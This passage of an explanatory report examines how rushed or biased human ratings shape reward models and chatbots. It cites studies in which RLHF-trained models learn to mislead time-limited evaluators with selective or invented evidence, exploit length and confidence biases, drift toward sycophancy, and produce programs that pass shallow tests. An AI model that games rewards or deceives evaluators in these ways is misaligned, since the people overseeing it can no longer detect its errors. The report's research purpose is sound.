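In a second test, Wu and Aji asked people to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. Crowdworkers still rated short answers with major errors at 955 for accuracy, almost the same as the 963 they gave short correct ones. This suggests they weren't checking the facts, since they had no need to weigh accuracy against anything else.

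Both experiments give good evidence that paid raters often judge answers by appearance, but neither shows that hurrying raters makes this worse. The timed readers in Pang and colleagues' experiment made many mistakes, but nobody tested whether those mistakes favoured longer or more confident answers. Haste probably strengthens the bias, because a rater can see an answer's length at a glance but needs time to check a date. So far, this is an inference from separate findings.

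### Do the labels lean one way?

Raters could all rely on superficial features and still disagree about which ones they prefer. One might prefer long answers because they look thorough, while another prefers short ones because they are quicker to read. If the two habits were equally common, they would mostly cancel out.

*Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, reports that human annotators tended to slightly favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. These preferences don't seem to cancel out completely. A hurried rater might have more reason than usual to avoid a very long answer, so haste needn't lead raters to choose the longer answer every time.

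Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for a bias among inconsistent annotators. They analysed two datasets in which people had rated chatbot replies or the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. In 44 cases, someone had given the identical exchange two scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers concluded that in 25 of the 44 cases the annotator probably had no real preference.

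In the harm dataset, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority judgement on whether a prompt was harmful flipped in 18.6 per cent of cases. Removing them also raised the average rating, which would not have happened if they had been guessing around the same average as everyone else.

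Part of this result may come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly every prompt above 90 will rarely give two scores 15 points apart, so severe raters tend to look consistent. The researchers also looked for inconsistency in pairs of similar prompts, but in more than half of those comparisons they expected one prompt to be more harmful than the other. The flips show that the choice of annotators matters a great deal, but not that the remaining annotators were right.

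Ghafouri and colleagues say that time pressure encourages snap judgements, but their main experiments don't test this. Those experiments cover repeated items and changes of wording, and no group of annotators had less time than another. The researchers also leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

### What the reward model can learn from a choice

A preference label records which answer the rater chose but not why. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes this as compressing a judgement about helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity into a single comparison. If a rater chooses the longer of two replies about the Suez Canal, the label used to train the reward model doesn't indicate whether she liked the detail, trusted the tone or believed the date.

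A reward model has to infer why raters preferred one answer to another from patterns across many pairs. Length is easy to detect in any text, but detecting a wrong date requires knowing the right one. Longer answers are also often better, because they may include a useful step or a warning. A reward model can therefore learn to favor length even from careful ratings, and then score longer answers higher when the extra words add nothing.

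Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, measured the correlation between an answer's length and its reward in five reward models. On a standard set of prompts, it averaged 0.32, ignoring whether it was positive or negative. An earlier study by Singhal and colleagues found that a chatbot trained against a reward model can exploit such a correlation. According to Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that reward model had learned from people's upvotes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and the chatbot produced long answers of lower quality.

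These findings are strong evidence that reward models pick up superficial features. They are weak evidence about rushed raters, because StackExchange users vote in their own time and nobody pays them to meet a target.

### How training amplifies a small lean

When developers train a chatbot with RLHF, they usually reward high-scoring answers and penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In theory, the best trade-off gives each answer y a probability of

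π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the original probability of the answer, r(y) is its reward, and β sets how heavily the developers penalise drift. Dividing by a small β magnifies small differences in reward.

In the last row of the first table, only 54 per cent of raters choose the long wrong answer, and its reward is 0.16 higher. If the chatbot originally gives the two answers equally often, after training it will give the wrong one 83 per cent of the time with β at 0.1, and 96 per cent of the time with β at 0.05.

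If only 40 per cent of the ratings are rushed, the same process helps, because the correct answer still has the higher reward. But the chatbot can also produce answers that the raters never compared. Suppose the wrong answer in the example is 100 words longer than the correct one, and the reward model has learned to add 0.5 for every extra 100 words. A wrong answer 300 words longer would then score 0.25 higher than the correct one. Training favours whatever scores highest, so it could lead the chatbot to such answers even though most raters chose correctly. This would be less likely if the data included enough of the very uneven pairs in which, according to *Cheems*, people prefer the shorter answer.

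An OpenAI experiment, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), comes closest to showing the whole process. Workers at Scale AI chose the best of four summaries, and the researchers used 60,000 of these choices to train a model. The trained model copied whole sentences from the original 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time for news articles.

The workers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time for Reddit and 84 per cent for news. They also preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the human-written summary 97 per cent of the time for Reddit and 89 per cent for news.

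The researchers suggest two explanations. The first is that copying is a simple way to be accurate, and the instructions told workers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. In a small check, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries from the copying model were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 of each type from the untrained model. But accuracy doesn't explain why workers preferred copied text to summaries written by people. The second is that copying is very easy to check, so workers who looked mainly for copying could work quickly.

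That would mean raters' haste shaped the model's behaviour, but the researchers present this as an interpretation. They didn't vary the workers' pace, and a clear instruction about copying might have prevented the problem without slowing anyone down. They were also training the model while the labels came in, so some poor labels had already reached the reward model by the time anyone identified the worker.

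### Convincing mistakes and flattery

A chatbot that exploits raters' shortcuts may become harder to supervise. Wen and colleagues tested this by measuring how well people could spot a model's errors before and after RLHF. In one experiment, small language models picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

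After the model was trained with one reward model, evaluators approved its answers 6 percentage points more often, although its accuracy had barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 65.1 per cent of its answers after training, up from 41.0 per cent. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than guessing between two answers. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

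In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded a model whenever its computer program passed the two simplest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot had run an average of only 2.4 simple tests on each program. Evaluators then had ten minutes to judge each program. After training, the share of programs they approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, again with little change in correctness, and their error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent. The trained model's programs were less readable and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

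The programming result is good evidence that optimisation can exploit a shortcut evaluators take. But the reward came from a fixed rule that imitated the evaluators' habits, not from their ratings. Wen and colleagues also tested evaluators only under time limits, so evaluators with an hour might have caught many of the same errors.

A company could mistake a more persuasive chatbot for a better one if it tests the chatbot with raters who have the same few minutes as the raters who supplied the training data. Their approval will rise whether the chatbot has become better or only more persuasive. The 2019 summarisation paper gives a similar warning about judging a model with the same pool of people who trained it.

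Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, could spread in the same way. Suppose a user writes that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 and asks for help with an essay about it. One reply agrees and starts on the essay, while another first corrects the date to 1869. A hurried rater can see immediately that the first reply is friendly and does what the user asked, but she has to check the date to see why the second is better.

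Hosking and colleagues cite research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that training on people's preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy. This makes it plausible that hurried ratings would add to the problem, but it doesn't separate the effect of haste from that of an ordinary liking for agreement, or from that of emotional strain, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest might draw raters towards comforting replies.

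### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Developers can try to correct a known bias in the reward model instead of changing how raters work. A simple method is to subtract points for length. Lamparth and colleagues found that this can push a chatbot towards a different superficial feature, an effect they call reward bias substitution.

They trained a small version of Meta's Llama model with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, which are words or parts of words. They repeated the training four times at each level. As the penalty rose, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who ran only that test would have seen shorter answers and no loss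 of accuracy.

Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging. "I'm not sure, but it may have been 1869" uses more tokens than "1869", and the shorter version sounds more certain. A reward model that scores confident answers higher discourages hedging further.

Without a length penalty, the model's confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The penalty therefore caused the rise in confidence and the loss of accuracy, and optimisation doesn't always make a chatbot overconfident. The experiment doesn't show that the added confidence made the model less accurate, because answering more briefly may have made it worse at trivia for other reasons.

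A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy, although it had no significant effect on sycophancy in the training experiment. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong in a personal dispute. After controlling for the model and the prompt, replies that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, apparently because agreeing with someone takes fewer words than tactfully explaining why they behaved badly.

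Standard tests can miss these side effects because they score the reward model on a fixed set of existing answers. In one check, a published correction for length reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04, but among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove mathematically that no score based only on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish removing a bias from moving it. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set, because the trained chatbot may write answers unlike any of them.

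They reviewed 30 published papers on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend optimising a chatbot against the corrected reward model, then measuring its length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy together. A developer who knows that hurried raters favour long answers would therefore be taking a risk by adding a length penalty instead of giving the raters more time, if more time would reduce the bias.

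### Would unhurried raters do any better?

Much of the evidence is also consistent with people liking long, confident and agreeable answers however much time they have. Experts in Wu and Aji's study leaned towards longer answers too, though less than any other group. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study passed attention checks more than 97 per cent of the time, so most weren't clicking at random. But the checks only required noticing that a reply answered a different question, which takes much less time than checking facts.

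The best evidence for the rival explanation comes from Wen and colleagues. Their first experiment used a reward model trained on ratings from an earlier study, which had told raters to do their best and set no time limit. They also tried one trained on votes from the public website Chatbot Arena. In both cases, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points. The problem can therefore occur even when raters have no time limit, although those raters may still have been unable to check the arguments properly.

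Haste could still make a shared bias worse, and a small change may matter more when careful raters are already biased. In the worked example, careful raters choose the correct answer 90 per cent of the time. If they chose it 60 per cent of the time instead, rushed raters would need to supply only 40 per cent of the ratings to bring the reward gap to zero. But if careful and rushed raters both chose it 45 per cent of the time, relaxing the time limit would not help, and the developer would need better instructions, fact-checking tools or different raters.

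Developers can't easily answer this question from the response times they already record. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested whether response times could improve reward models on MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons, on the assumption that people decide faster when they have a stronger preference. The method compared each annotator's times only with each other, to allow for slow readers, but the reward model still performed poorly. An annotator might respond quickly because the choice is easy, the subject is familiar or they are guessing carelessly.

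A direct test would randomly assign raters either two or ten minutes to compare the same pairs of answers. The answers would vary in length and confidence, and experts would have checked their facts in advance. Researchers would train a separate reward model on each group's ratings, then use each reward model to train a chatbot. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find, though AI companies may have run one privately.

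The experiment should compare the groups at equal budgets as well as at equal numbers of ratings, because the two-minute group could supply about five times as many ratings for the same wages. The extra ratings could make up for random mistakes, but not for a preference for long and confident answers that the raters share.

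## Can checking, averaging and automation make up for poor conditions?

Rushed labels are cheap, so a developer might reasonably accept the mistakes and clean the data afterwards. If rushed labels cost a third as much as careful ones, the developer can buy three per item for the same money and keep the majority answer. It could also test annotators, train models in ways that tolerate errors, or have software do the labeling. How well these methods work depends mostly on whether the annotators' mistakes are random or shared.

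### What majority voting can fix

Suppose three annotators answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Adding these together gives

3p² − 2p³

In the wheelchair-access experiment by Laux and colleagues, people given the vague standard were 74.9 per cent accurate. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of three would be 84.3 per cent accurate. That is close to the 85.6 per cent that individuals averaged with clear rules, but it takes three times as many labels. Five votes would exceed the clear-rules average, at 89.5 per cent. Three votes under clear rules would reach 94.4 per cent.

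These figures are too optimistic, because annotators who don't know that a ramp needs a handrail tend to pass the same ramps. Suppose each annotator is right 90 per cent of the time on 80 of 100 photographs, but only 14.5 per cent of the time on the other 20, which are misleading. Average accuracy is still 74.9 per cent, but voting helps much less.

| Labels per photograph | Accuracy if all photographs are equally hard | Accuracy if a fifth are misleading |
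|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| 3 | 84.3% | 78.9% |
| 5 | 89.5% | 79.8% |
| Very many | Almost 100% | 80.0% |

If a hypothetical 20 per cent of photographs misled more than half the annotators, a majority vote with enough annotators would get those photographs wrong and the rest right, so accuracy couldn't rise above 80 per cent. In this example, one label made under clear rules would be better than the majority vote of a thousand made without them. The real ceiling would depend on the actual share of misleading photographs.

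*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) points out that majority voting treats crowdworkers' answers as independent and equally good, when they are neither. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others. Someone who mislabels a golden retriever is more likely to choose "Labrador" than "Chihuahua", so people who get it wrong will often agree with each other.

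Statistical models can improve on a simple vote by giving more weight to better annotators. If one annotator is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent, a majority vote is right only 79 per cent of the time, and the client would do better to use the best annotator's labels alone. Without known answers, these models estimate each annotator's accuracy largely from how well they agree with the rest. If most of the group has misread the instructions, the one person who understood them will look unreliable and get less weight.

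### Testing annotators on known answers

Gold questions avoid this problem because the correct answer comes from outside the group. According to Jin and colleagues, platforms use them both in a quiz before the task and during the task itself. A platform that removes a low scorer typically discards all of that person's answers and has others redo the work, so filtering also takes time and money.

A small number of gold questions gives only a rough measure of accuracy. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* mentions a rule of thumb from research on estimation tasks that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels, which gives 20 for 400 labels. An annotator who is right 75 per cent of the time would score between 65 and 85 per cent on those 20 questions about four times in five. If the client reuses a small set of questions,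 workers may also recognise them and warn each other through browser plug-ins.

Clients usually keep gold questions secret, but the face-labelling experiment in the same paper used visible gold, which means showing workers the correct answer after they finish a test item. Each of the 140 photographs contained 1 to 14 faces. The researchers scored how closely workers' boxes overlapped the correct ones and gave a zero for every missed face.

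| Arrangement | Average score, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No test items | 73.7 |
| One visible test item for every four ordinary ones, with a warning about low scores | 75.5 |
| The same, with a bonus for high scores instead of the warning | 74.7 |
| Improved version | 79.3 |

The improved version showed workers a running score and paid bonuses according to their level. It tested people often at the start and less often later, but anyone who failed a test item immediately got another. It blocked workers who failed three in a row and had a low average. Workers took an average of 168 seconds per photograph in this version and 183 seconds with no test items, so the better boxes didn't take longer to draw.

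Some of the gain may come from losing weaker workers. The improved version could block people, and many workers in the visible-gold groups left after a few photographs. The tests may also have kept people careful, since quality declined over the course of the job without tests and held steady when tests appeared regularly.

This is good evidence that checking can improve labels, but it only partly supports leaving conditions as they are. The workers got an explicit standard and quick feedback, which many annotators lack. A vendor that copied only the secret tests and the blocking would leave out the part that taught workers how to do the task.

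### When there is no right answer to check

Two 2025 papers by Liu and colleagues, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* and *How Humans Help LLMs*, examine how to check preference labels, which often have no right answer. Both use a principal-agent model from economics. The company (the principal) offers a contract, and the annotator (the agent) then chooses her level of commitment, from 0 to 1, by weighing her pay against the effort. The company weighs the value of better data against what it pays her.

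One way to check her labels is to compare them with an expert's. If her commitment is η, the chance that they agree is

(1 + cη) / 2

The value c measures how strongly careful annotators and experts favour the same reply. On pairs where 90 per cent of both groups prefer the same reply, c is 0.64, so a fully committed annotator agrees with the expert 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for one who flips a coin. On pairs that split both groups 60–40, c is 0.04, and the committed annotator agrees 52 per cent of the time. To tell the committed annotator from the coin-flipper with a 5 per cent risk of error either way, the company would need about 20 of the clearer pairs or nearly 7,000 of the closer ones.

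Real data fall somewhere in between. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues estimate that, on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator. An annotator might produce 1,000 labels a week, so a company that could afford this much checking could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

Their alternative is to show an annotator some pairs twice. An annotator who chooses at random repeats her earlier choice half the time, while a careful one nearly always does, even if other careful people disagree with her. This method is cheaper and doesn't penalize differences of opinion. But an annotator who always picks the longer reply would also repeat all her choices, so the company would count her as fully committed.

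The papers' main result concerns how annotators respond to a pass-or-fail bonus. Suppose a company pays the bonus to anyone who gets at least 80 per cent of the gold questions right. With 25 questions, an annotator who wants a 97 per cent chance of the bonus has to be right about 90 per cent of the time, to allow for bad luck. With 400 questions, she needs only about 83.5 per cent. More precise checking lets her ease off unless the company raises the pass mark, so extra gold questions help less than ordinary statistics would suggest.

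In theory, paying annotators in proportion to the share of checks they pass works better than a pass-or-fail bonus. With four times as many checks, the company's loss from not seeing effort directly falls by about three-quarters under proportional pay, compared with a little over half under the bonus. However, *How Humans Help LLMs* holds the number of labels fixed, so annotators can't earn more by working faster. Its model therefore omits the conflict between speed and care that Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts under piece rates.

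Choosing the gold questions could introduce its own bias. Liu and colleagues suggest using the pairs an existing reward model is most certain about. In most of the six datasets they tested, the reward model agreed with people on more than 90 per cent of these pairs. But if it had already learned to favour long answers, some of its gold questions could reward raters for favouring them too. They also suggest having experts review the selection, which would help if the experts had time to check the answers.

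Asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal much either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people on Prolific choose the better of two chatbot replies and then justify the choice. In a fifth of the trials, the next page secretly showed the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91 per cent of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected reply. This shows that a rater can write a sensible explanation for a choice she didn't make. It doesn't show that the original choices were careless, because participants had no reason to expect a trick and couldn't see the two replies side by side.

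### Training that tolerates errors

Developers can also try to correct for bad labels during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that skips the reward model. It assumes that a known share ε of the labels is the wrong way round, at random. When a label says that A beat B, the corrected training loss is

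[(1 − ε) × L(A over B) − ε × L(B over A)] / (1 − 2ε)

L is the ordinary loss, which training reduces. If many people label the same pair and a share s of them choose A, the formula has the same effect as replacing s with (s − ε) / (1 − 2ε). For example, if 90 per cent of raters prefer the correct answer but a fifth of the labels are flipped at random (ε = 0.2), only 74 per cent of the labels favour the correct answer. The correction restores the figure to 90 per cent.

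The same correction can make a shared bias worse, because it moves every split further from 50–50 in the direction the labels already lean. In the earlier example where rushed raters supplied 80 per cent of the ratings, only 46 per cent of the labels favoured the correct answer. With ε at 0.2, the formula lowers that to 43 per cent.

The developer also has to know ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that a range of 5 to 20 per cent covers most real datasets, but *How Humans Help LLMs* cites research that found rates above 20 per cent in many of them. At 50 per cent, the labels contain no information to recover, and the formula divides by zero.

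*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested a small language model on biased labels, some of which the researchers had flipped according to reply length so that the data favoured shorter replies. Once they had flipped 20 per cent or more, an existing method designed to handle noise did worse than ordinary DPO. The paper's own method, which doesn't try to model the noise, held up better but still lost accuracy.

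Models tolerate random errors fairly well. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels randomly corrupted performed about as well as one trained on the original data, although performance on harder conversations and reasoning tasks fell more as the noise increased. Shifting the ratings systematically made almost no difference, so systematic error is sometimes harmless. A rater who scores everything a point too high still ranks the answers correctly, unlike one who gives extra points for length.

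Standard tests may also understate the damage from random errors. Wu swapped up to half the labels in a public dataset and trained two small reward models on the altered data. With 10 per cent swapped, accuracy at picking the preferred reply fell by only 0.9 points. But the average reward gap between preferred and rejected replies halved in the smaller model once 16 per cent of labels were swapped, and in the larger model at 33 per cent.

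A developer can compensate for a smaller gap by giving rewards more weight in training. Wu therefore also tested whether the reward models could pick the best of up to 64 replies, which depends only on how the replies are ranked. The benefit shrank as the labels got worse. With half the labels swapped, the reward model did no better than choosing at random, although its choices looked increasingly good by its own scores. The correlation between its scores and reply length also rose from 0.16 to 0.39, so random mistakes by raters may leave a reward model with a systematic bias.

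Which pairs were mislabelled mattered more than how many. When Wu swapped 30 per cent of the labels on the clearest pairs, the reward models kept most of what they had learned, but when the same number were swapped on the closest pairs, the models lost nearly all of it. Raters with little time or poor instructions probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so a test that spreads errors evenly may understate the harm of poor conditions. But Wu used one dataset and models far smaller than today's chatbots.

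### Using AI to judge the answers

A developer can replace raters with a language model that compares the replies, which is known as AI feedback. The model isn't affected by fatigue or target times. But if it favors confident answers, that bias will affect all its labels, and averaging repeated labels won't remove it. The model may have learned the bias from hurried raters. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) warns that AI-generated labels can introduce systematic bias as well as random noise.

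Wu tested fifteen language models as judges by calmly telling each one that it had chosen the reply it had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the false statement, while the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 per cent of the time. In another test, the experimenter described the choice correctly but pressed the model to change it. Across thirteen models, the median rate at which they did so was 91.4 per cent. This is weak evidence against AI feedback in general, because nobody argues with an automated judge in ordinary use and newer models may be less likely to change their answers under pressure. But it suggests that a judge's answer can depend on how the developer words the request.

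Annotators sometimes automate the work themselves, as the earlier accounts of ChatGPT in Brazil and Gemini at GlobalLogic showed. This may make individual labels more accurate. For example, an annotator who is right 75 per cent of the time alone would do better by copying a chatbot that is right 85 per cent of the time.

But if three annotators copy the same answer from the same chatbot, their majority is still right only 85 per cent of the time. The client has paid three people for an answer it could have got directly from the chatbot, and their perfect agreement makes the labels look excellent. Gold questions would catch the copying only where the chatbot was wrong. The two accounts can't show how common copying is, but they suggest that short deadlines encourage it. Banning chatbots without allowing more time might therefore replace copied answers with guesses.

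### Automatic checks still need correct answers

Developers can often do without judges for maths and programming. A program compares the model's answer with a stored solution, or runs the model's code on tests, and gives a reward if the answer or code passes. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) explains that such checks replace reward models learned from people's preferences, but that research has largely neglected what happens when the stored solutions are wrong.

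Some earlier studies found that models could learn maths almost as well from wrong solutions as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a dataset in which every solution was supposedly wrong and found that at least 16 per cent were right. When they removed those and trained a model on the rest, its accuracy on a standard maths test was 9 per cent lower than with correct solutions. When half the solutions were wrong, training methods that should have helped did no better than the basic one.

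Zhu and Kang also tested real human errors, in a dataset where people had turned ordinary questions into database queries. They checked 600 examples and had to correct 372. Across five models, training on the uncorrected examples lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 per cent. Zhu and Kang attribute the errors to ambiguous language and complicated data, so the result shows how much human mistakes can reduce accuracy, but not that poor working conditions caused them.

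*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that most models tolerated more error, doing about as well with up to 30 per cent of rewards wrong as with correct ones. One family of models coped with 70 per cent wrong on maths and science, but on problems about graphs its performance fell when 50 per cent were wrong. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Zhu and Kang, who found only a 1.5 per cent loss when a tenth of the maths solutions were wrong. Their database examples had an error rate of 62 per cent, about twice the level that most models tolerated in the other study.

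AI can help find such errors. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list all the valid solutions to each maths problem and another model to compare answers with that list. They inspected samples by hand and refined the instructions until they found no mistakes in 100 cases. But for the database queries, one researcher wrote each correction and another verified it.

### The work left for people

People still do much of the work behind automated training. The research organisation Epoch AI describes reinforcement learning environments as central to how leading companies train their models. These are simulated settings, such as a copy of a website, with tasks for the model and a way to score its attempts. Epoch AI cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, environments for computer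 use need a lot of routine software engineering, much of which AI companies outsource.

Human data can also cost far more than computing. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Kang estimates that 600 high-quality annotations for a model that writes database queries cost about $60,000, while training the model cost $360. This is one small project and the labelling cost is a guess, but even if it were ten times too high, the annotations would still cost about 17 times as much as the computing.

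Companies also still pay people to compare answers. Anthropic uses workers from data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to make a model misbehave), according to its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 still has a section on crowdworkers. None of this shows how many human ratings a leading model needs, since spending on environments pays for software as well as labels.

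The remaining work varies in how much it depends on working conditions. An automatic test can find a broken button on a website that someone copied in a hurry, but a person rushing to write a problem and its solution may get the solution wrong, and the training program will then treat it as correct. In Zhu and Kang's maths experiments, the model tried each problem 16 times in each of three passes through the data, so one wrong solution could affect the scoring of 48 attempts. Voting among three solutions would reduce such errors, but at $100 a solution, it would add $200 to the cost of each problem.

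If developers automate the easy items first, preference and safety work may also become more sensitive to working conditions. People would then label mostly the pairs that no program can settle. Short deadlines and vague instructions are likely to do the most damage on those pairs, and Wu found that wrong labels on them did the most harm to reward models. This prediction is an inference.

On the other hand, specialists may get better terms than the annotators they replace. Outlier's advertised rates for experts are well above the median in the survey of US data workers. A developer can also more easily afford a second expert for 600 difficult tasks than for a million photographs. The second expert would catch many slips, but people who work from the same unclear instructions tend to miss the same errors, as the quality checkers did in the surgical-image study.

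## Why is the effect of working conditions on data quality hard to measure?

A second expert can tell a developer how many labels are wrong, but not whether better conditions would have prevented the mistakes. To find that out, the developer would need to know what the same annotators would have done with the same items under different conditions.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a vendor raises the time limit for comparing two chatbot replies from two minutes to ten. Let Y₁ be the quality of the label that an annotator gives with ten minutes, and Y₀ the quality of the label that she would give to the same item with two. The effect of the longer limit is the average of

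Y₁ − Y₀

across the same items and the same pool of annotators, with pay, instructions and everything else unchanged. An annotator can see an item for the first time only once, so one of the two values is always missing. Random assignment gets around this. If chance decides who gets which limit, the two groups will be alike on average, and each group's results can stand in for the other's missing ones.

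This is a narrow question. A client deciding whether to raise pay may also want to know who else would apply if pay rose, and finding that out requires a different experiment.

### Harder items and different people

Without random assignment, annotators working under different conditions usually differ from the start. Platforms tend to pay specialists more and give them harder questions. In an invented example, two projects employ equally able people at different pay rates, and the higher rate makes annotators more accurate on both easy and hard items.

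| | Standard project, $15 an hour | Specialist project, $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 828 of 900 right (92%) | 190 of 200 right (95%) |
| Hard items | 70 of 100 right (70%) | 624 of 800 right (78%) |
| All items | 898 of 1,000 right (89.8%) | 814 of 1,000 right (81.4%) |

Annotators would have got 74.4 per cent of the specialist project's items right at $15 an hour, and the higher rate raised that by 7.0 points. But the project's harder items lowered accuracy by 15.4 points, so someone who saw only the last row would wrongly conclude that higher pay had reduced accuracy by 8.4 points.

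Comparing easy items with easy items and hard with hard solves the problem here only because the table has two levels of difficulty. A real vendor might label both school chemistry and research chemistry "hard". If the better-paid project got most of the research questions, higher pay could still appear to lower data quality within that category.

Working conditions also affect who takes the job. Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2024) offered short-term data-entry jobs to women in West Bengal, and 15 per cent accepted when the job was in an office, compared with 48 per cent when they could do it at home while looking after children. Two vendors offering those terms would have different workforces, so any difference in their data could come from the conditions or the people.

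In *Working from Home, Worker Sorting and Development*, Atkin, Schoar and Shinde (2023) separated the effect of the workplace from differences between the workers who choose it. They hired 235 people in Chennai for eight weeks of data entry and randomly assigned them to work at home or in an office, with the same laptops, tasks, pay and 35-hour week. The home workers typed 18 per cent fewer correct characters per minute, and their accuracy was about 2.5 percentage points lower.

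Before assigning people to home or office, the researchers tested their typing and asked where they preferred to work. Those who preferred home were initially 12 per cent faster, but working at home slowed them by 27 per cent. If everyone had worked where they preferred, the home workers would probably have looked only about 15 per cent slower than the office workers, because their higher initial speed would have masked nearly half of the slowdown.

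### Conditions that change together

Even a vendor that kept the same people and the same items might not know which condition affected label quality. The freelancer who described her isolating onboarding to Bianet said that the client soon cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled at the same time. If the labels got worse, the cause could have been the shorter limit, the unpaid overruns, competition for tasks or the newcomers' inexperience. Following only the original annotators would rule out the newcomers' inexperience but not the other three causes.

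Comparing vendors has the same weakness, because a vendor that pays well may also write better guidelines and keep its staff longer. Statistical adjustment won't help much, because the 30 or so vendors that Silva found are too few to separate the effects of seven conditions that often improve or worsen together.

The effects of some conditions can't be separated even in principle. Suppose annotators are 90 per cent accurate with no time limit, 88 per cent accurate with a limit if the vendor pays for overruns, and 78 per cent accurate with a limit if it doesn't. The limit lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points under one pay rule and 12 under the other, so its effect has no single size. A client can still learn from these figures that paying for overruns would recover 10 of the 12 points without changing the limit.

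### No agreed answer key

All of these comparisons require a way to score the labels. Many chatbot ratings have no reference answer, and when annotators take the same shortcut, their agreement can rise while their labels become less valid.

*Annotation Sensitivity* shows that task layout can change annotators' labels, but not which layout produces more accurate ones. The researchers randomly assigned 917 annotators to five layouts of the same task, and each group labelled the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Annotators labelled 26.8 per cent of tweets as hate speech when both questions were on one screen, and 33.5 per cent when they went through all their tweets for hate speech first and then again for offensive language. The researchers don't treat any set of labels as correct, so they can't tell whether annotators missed hate speech in the first layout or labelled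 too many tweets as hate speech in the second.

A vendor could use its own majority labels as an answer key, but this might give less accurate annotators higher scores. Suppose that on 15 per cent of pairs, most hurried annotators choose a long, wrong reply, and the vendor treats their choice as correct. An annotator with plenty of time who gets every pair right would score 85 per cent, while a hurried one who always sides with the majority would score 100. The vendor would conclude that extra time lowers quality.

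### Tracing an effect to a finished model

Finished models are trained on data from many sources, which can dilute the effect of one vendor's working conditions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates how much AI companies disclose, covers data from public datasets, web crawling, the company's own users, licensing deals, paid human work and other models. If one vendor supplies a tenth of a company's comparisons between replies, and its time limits make raters 10 percentage points more likely to choose the longer reply, the preference for longer replies across all the comparisons rises by only 1 percentage point.

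Training could amplify the bias in hurried annotators' ratings, but an outsider comparing this year's chatbot with last year's couldn't attribute the change to the annotation vendor, because the chatbot's developer will also have changed much else. The bias may even reach training examples that no annotator touched, if an earlier model trained on the hurried ratings wrote them.

*Annotation Sensitivity* could trace the effect because it trained a separate small language model on each layout's labels and kept everything else the same. It repeated each training run ten times to average out chance differences. In tests on labels from all five layouts, the models' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) ranged from 77.2 to 80.2 per cent.

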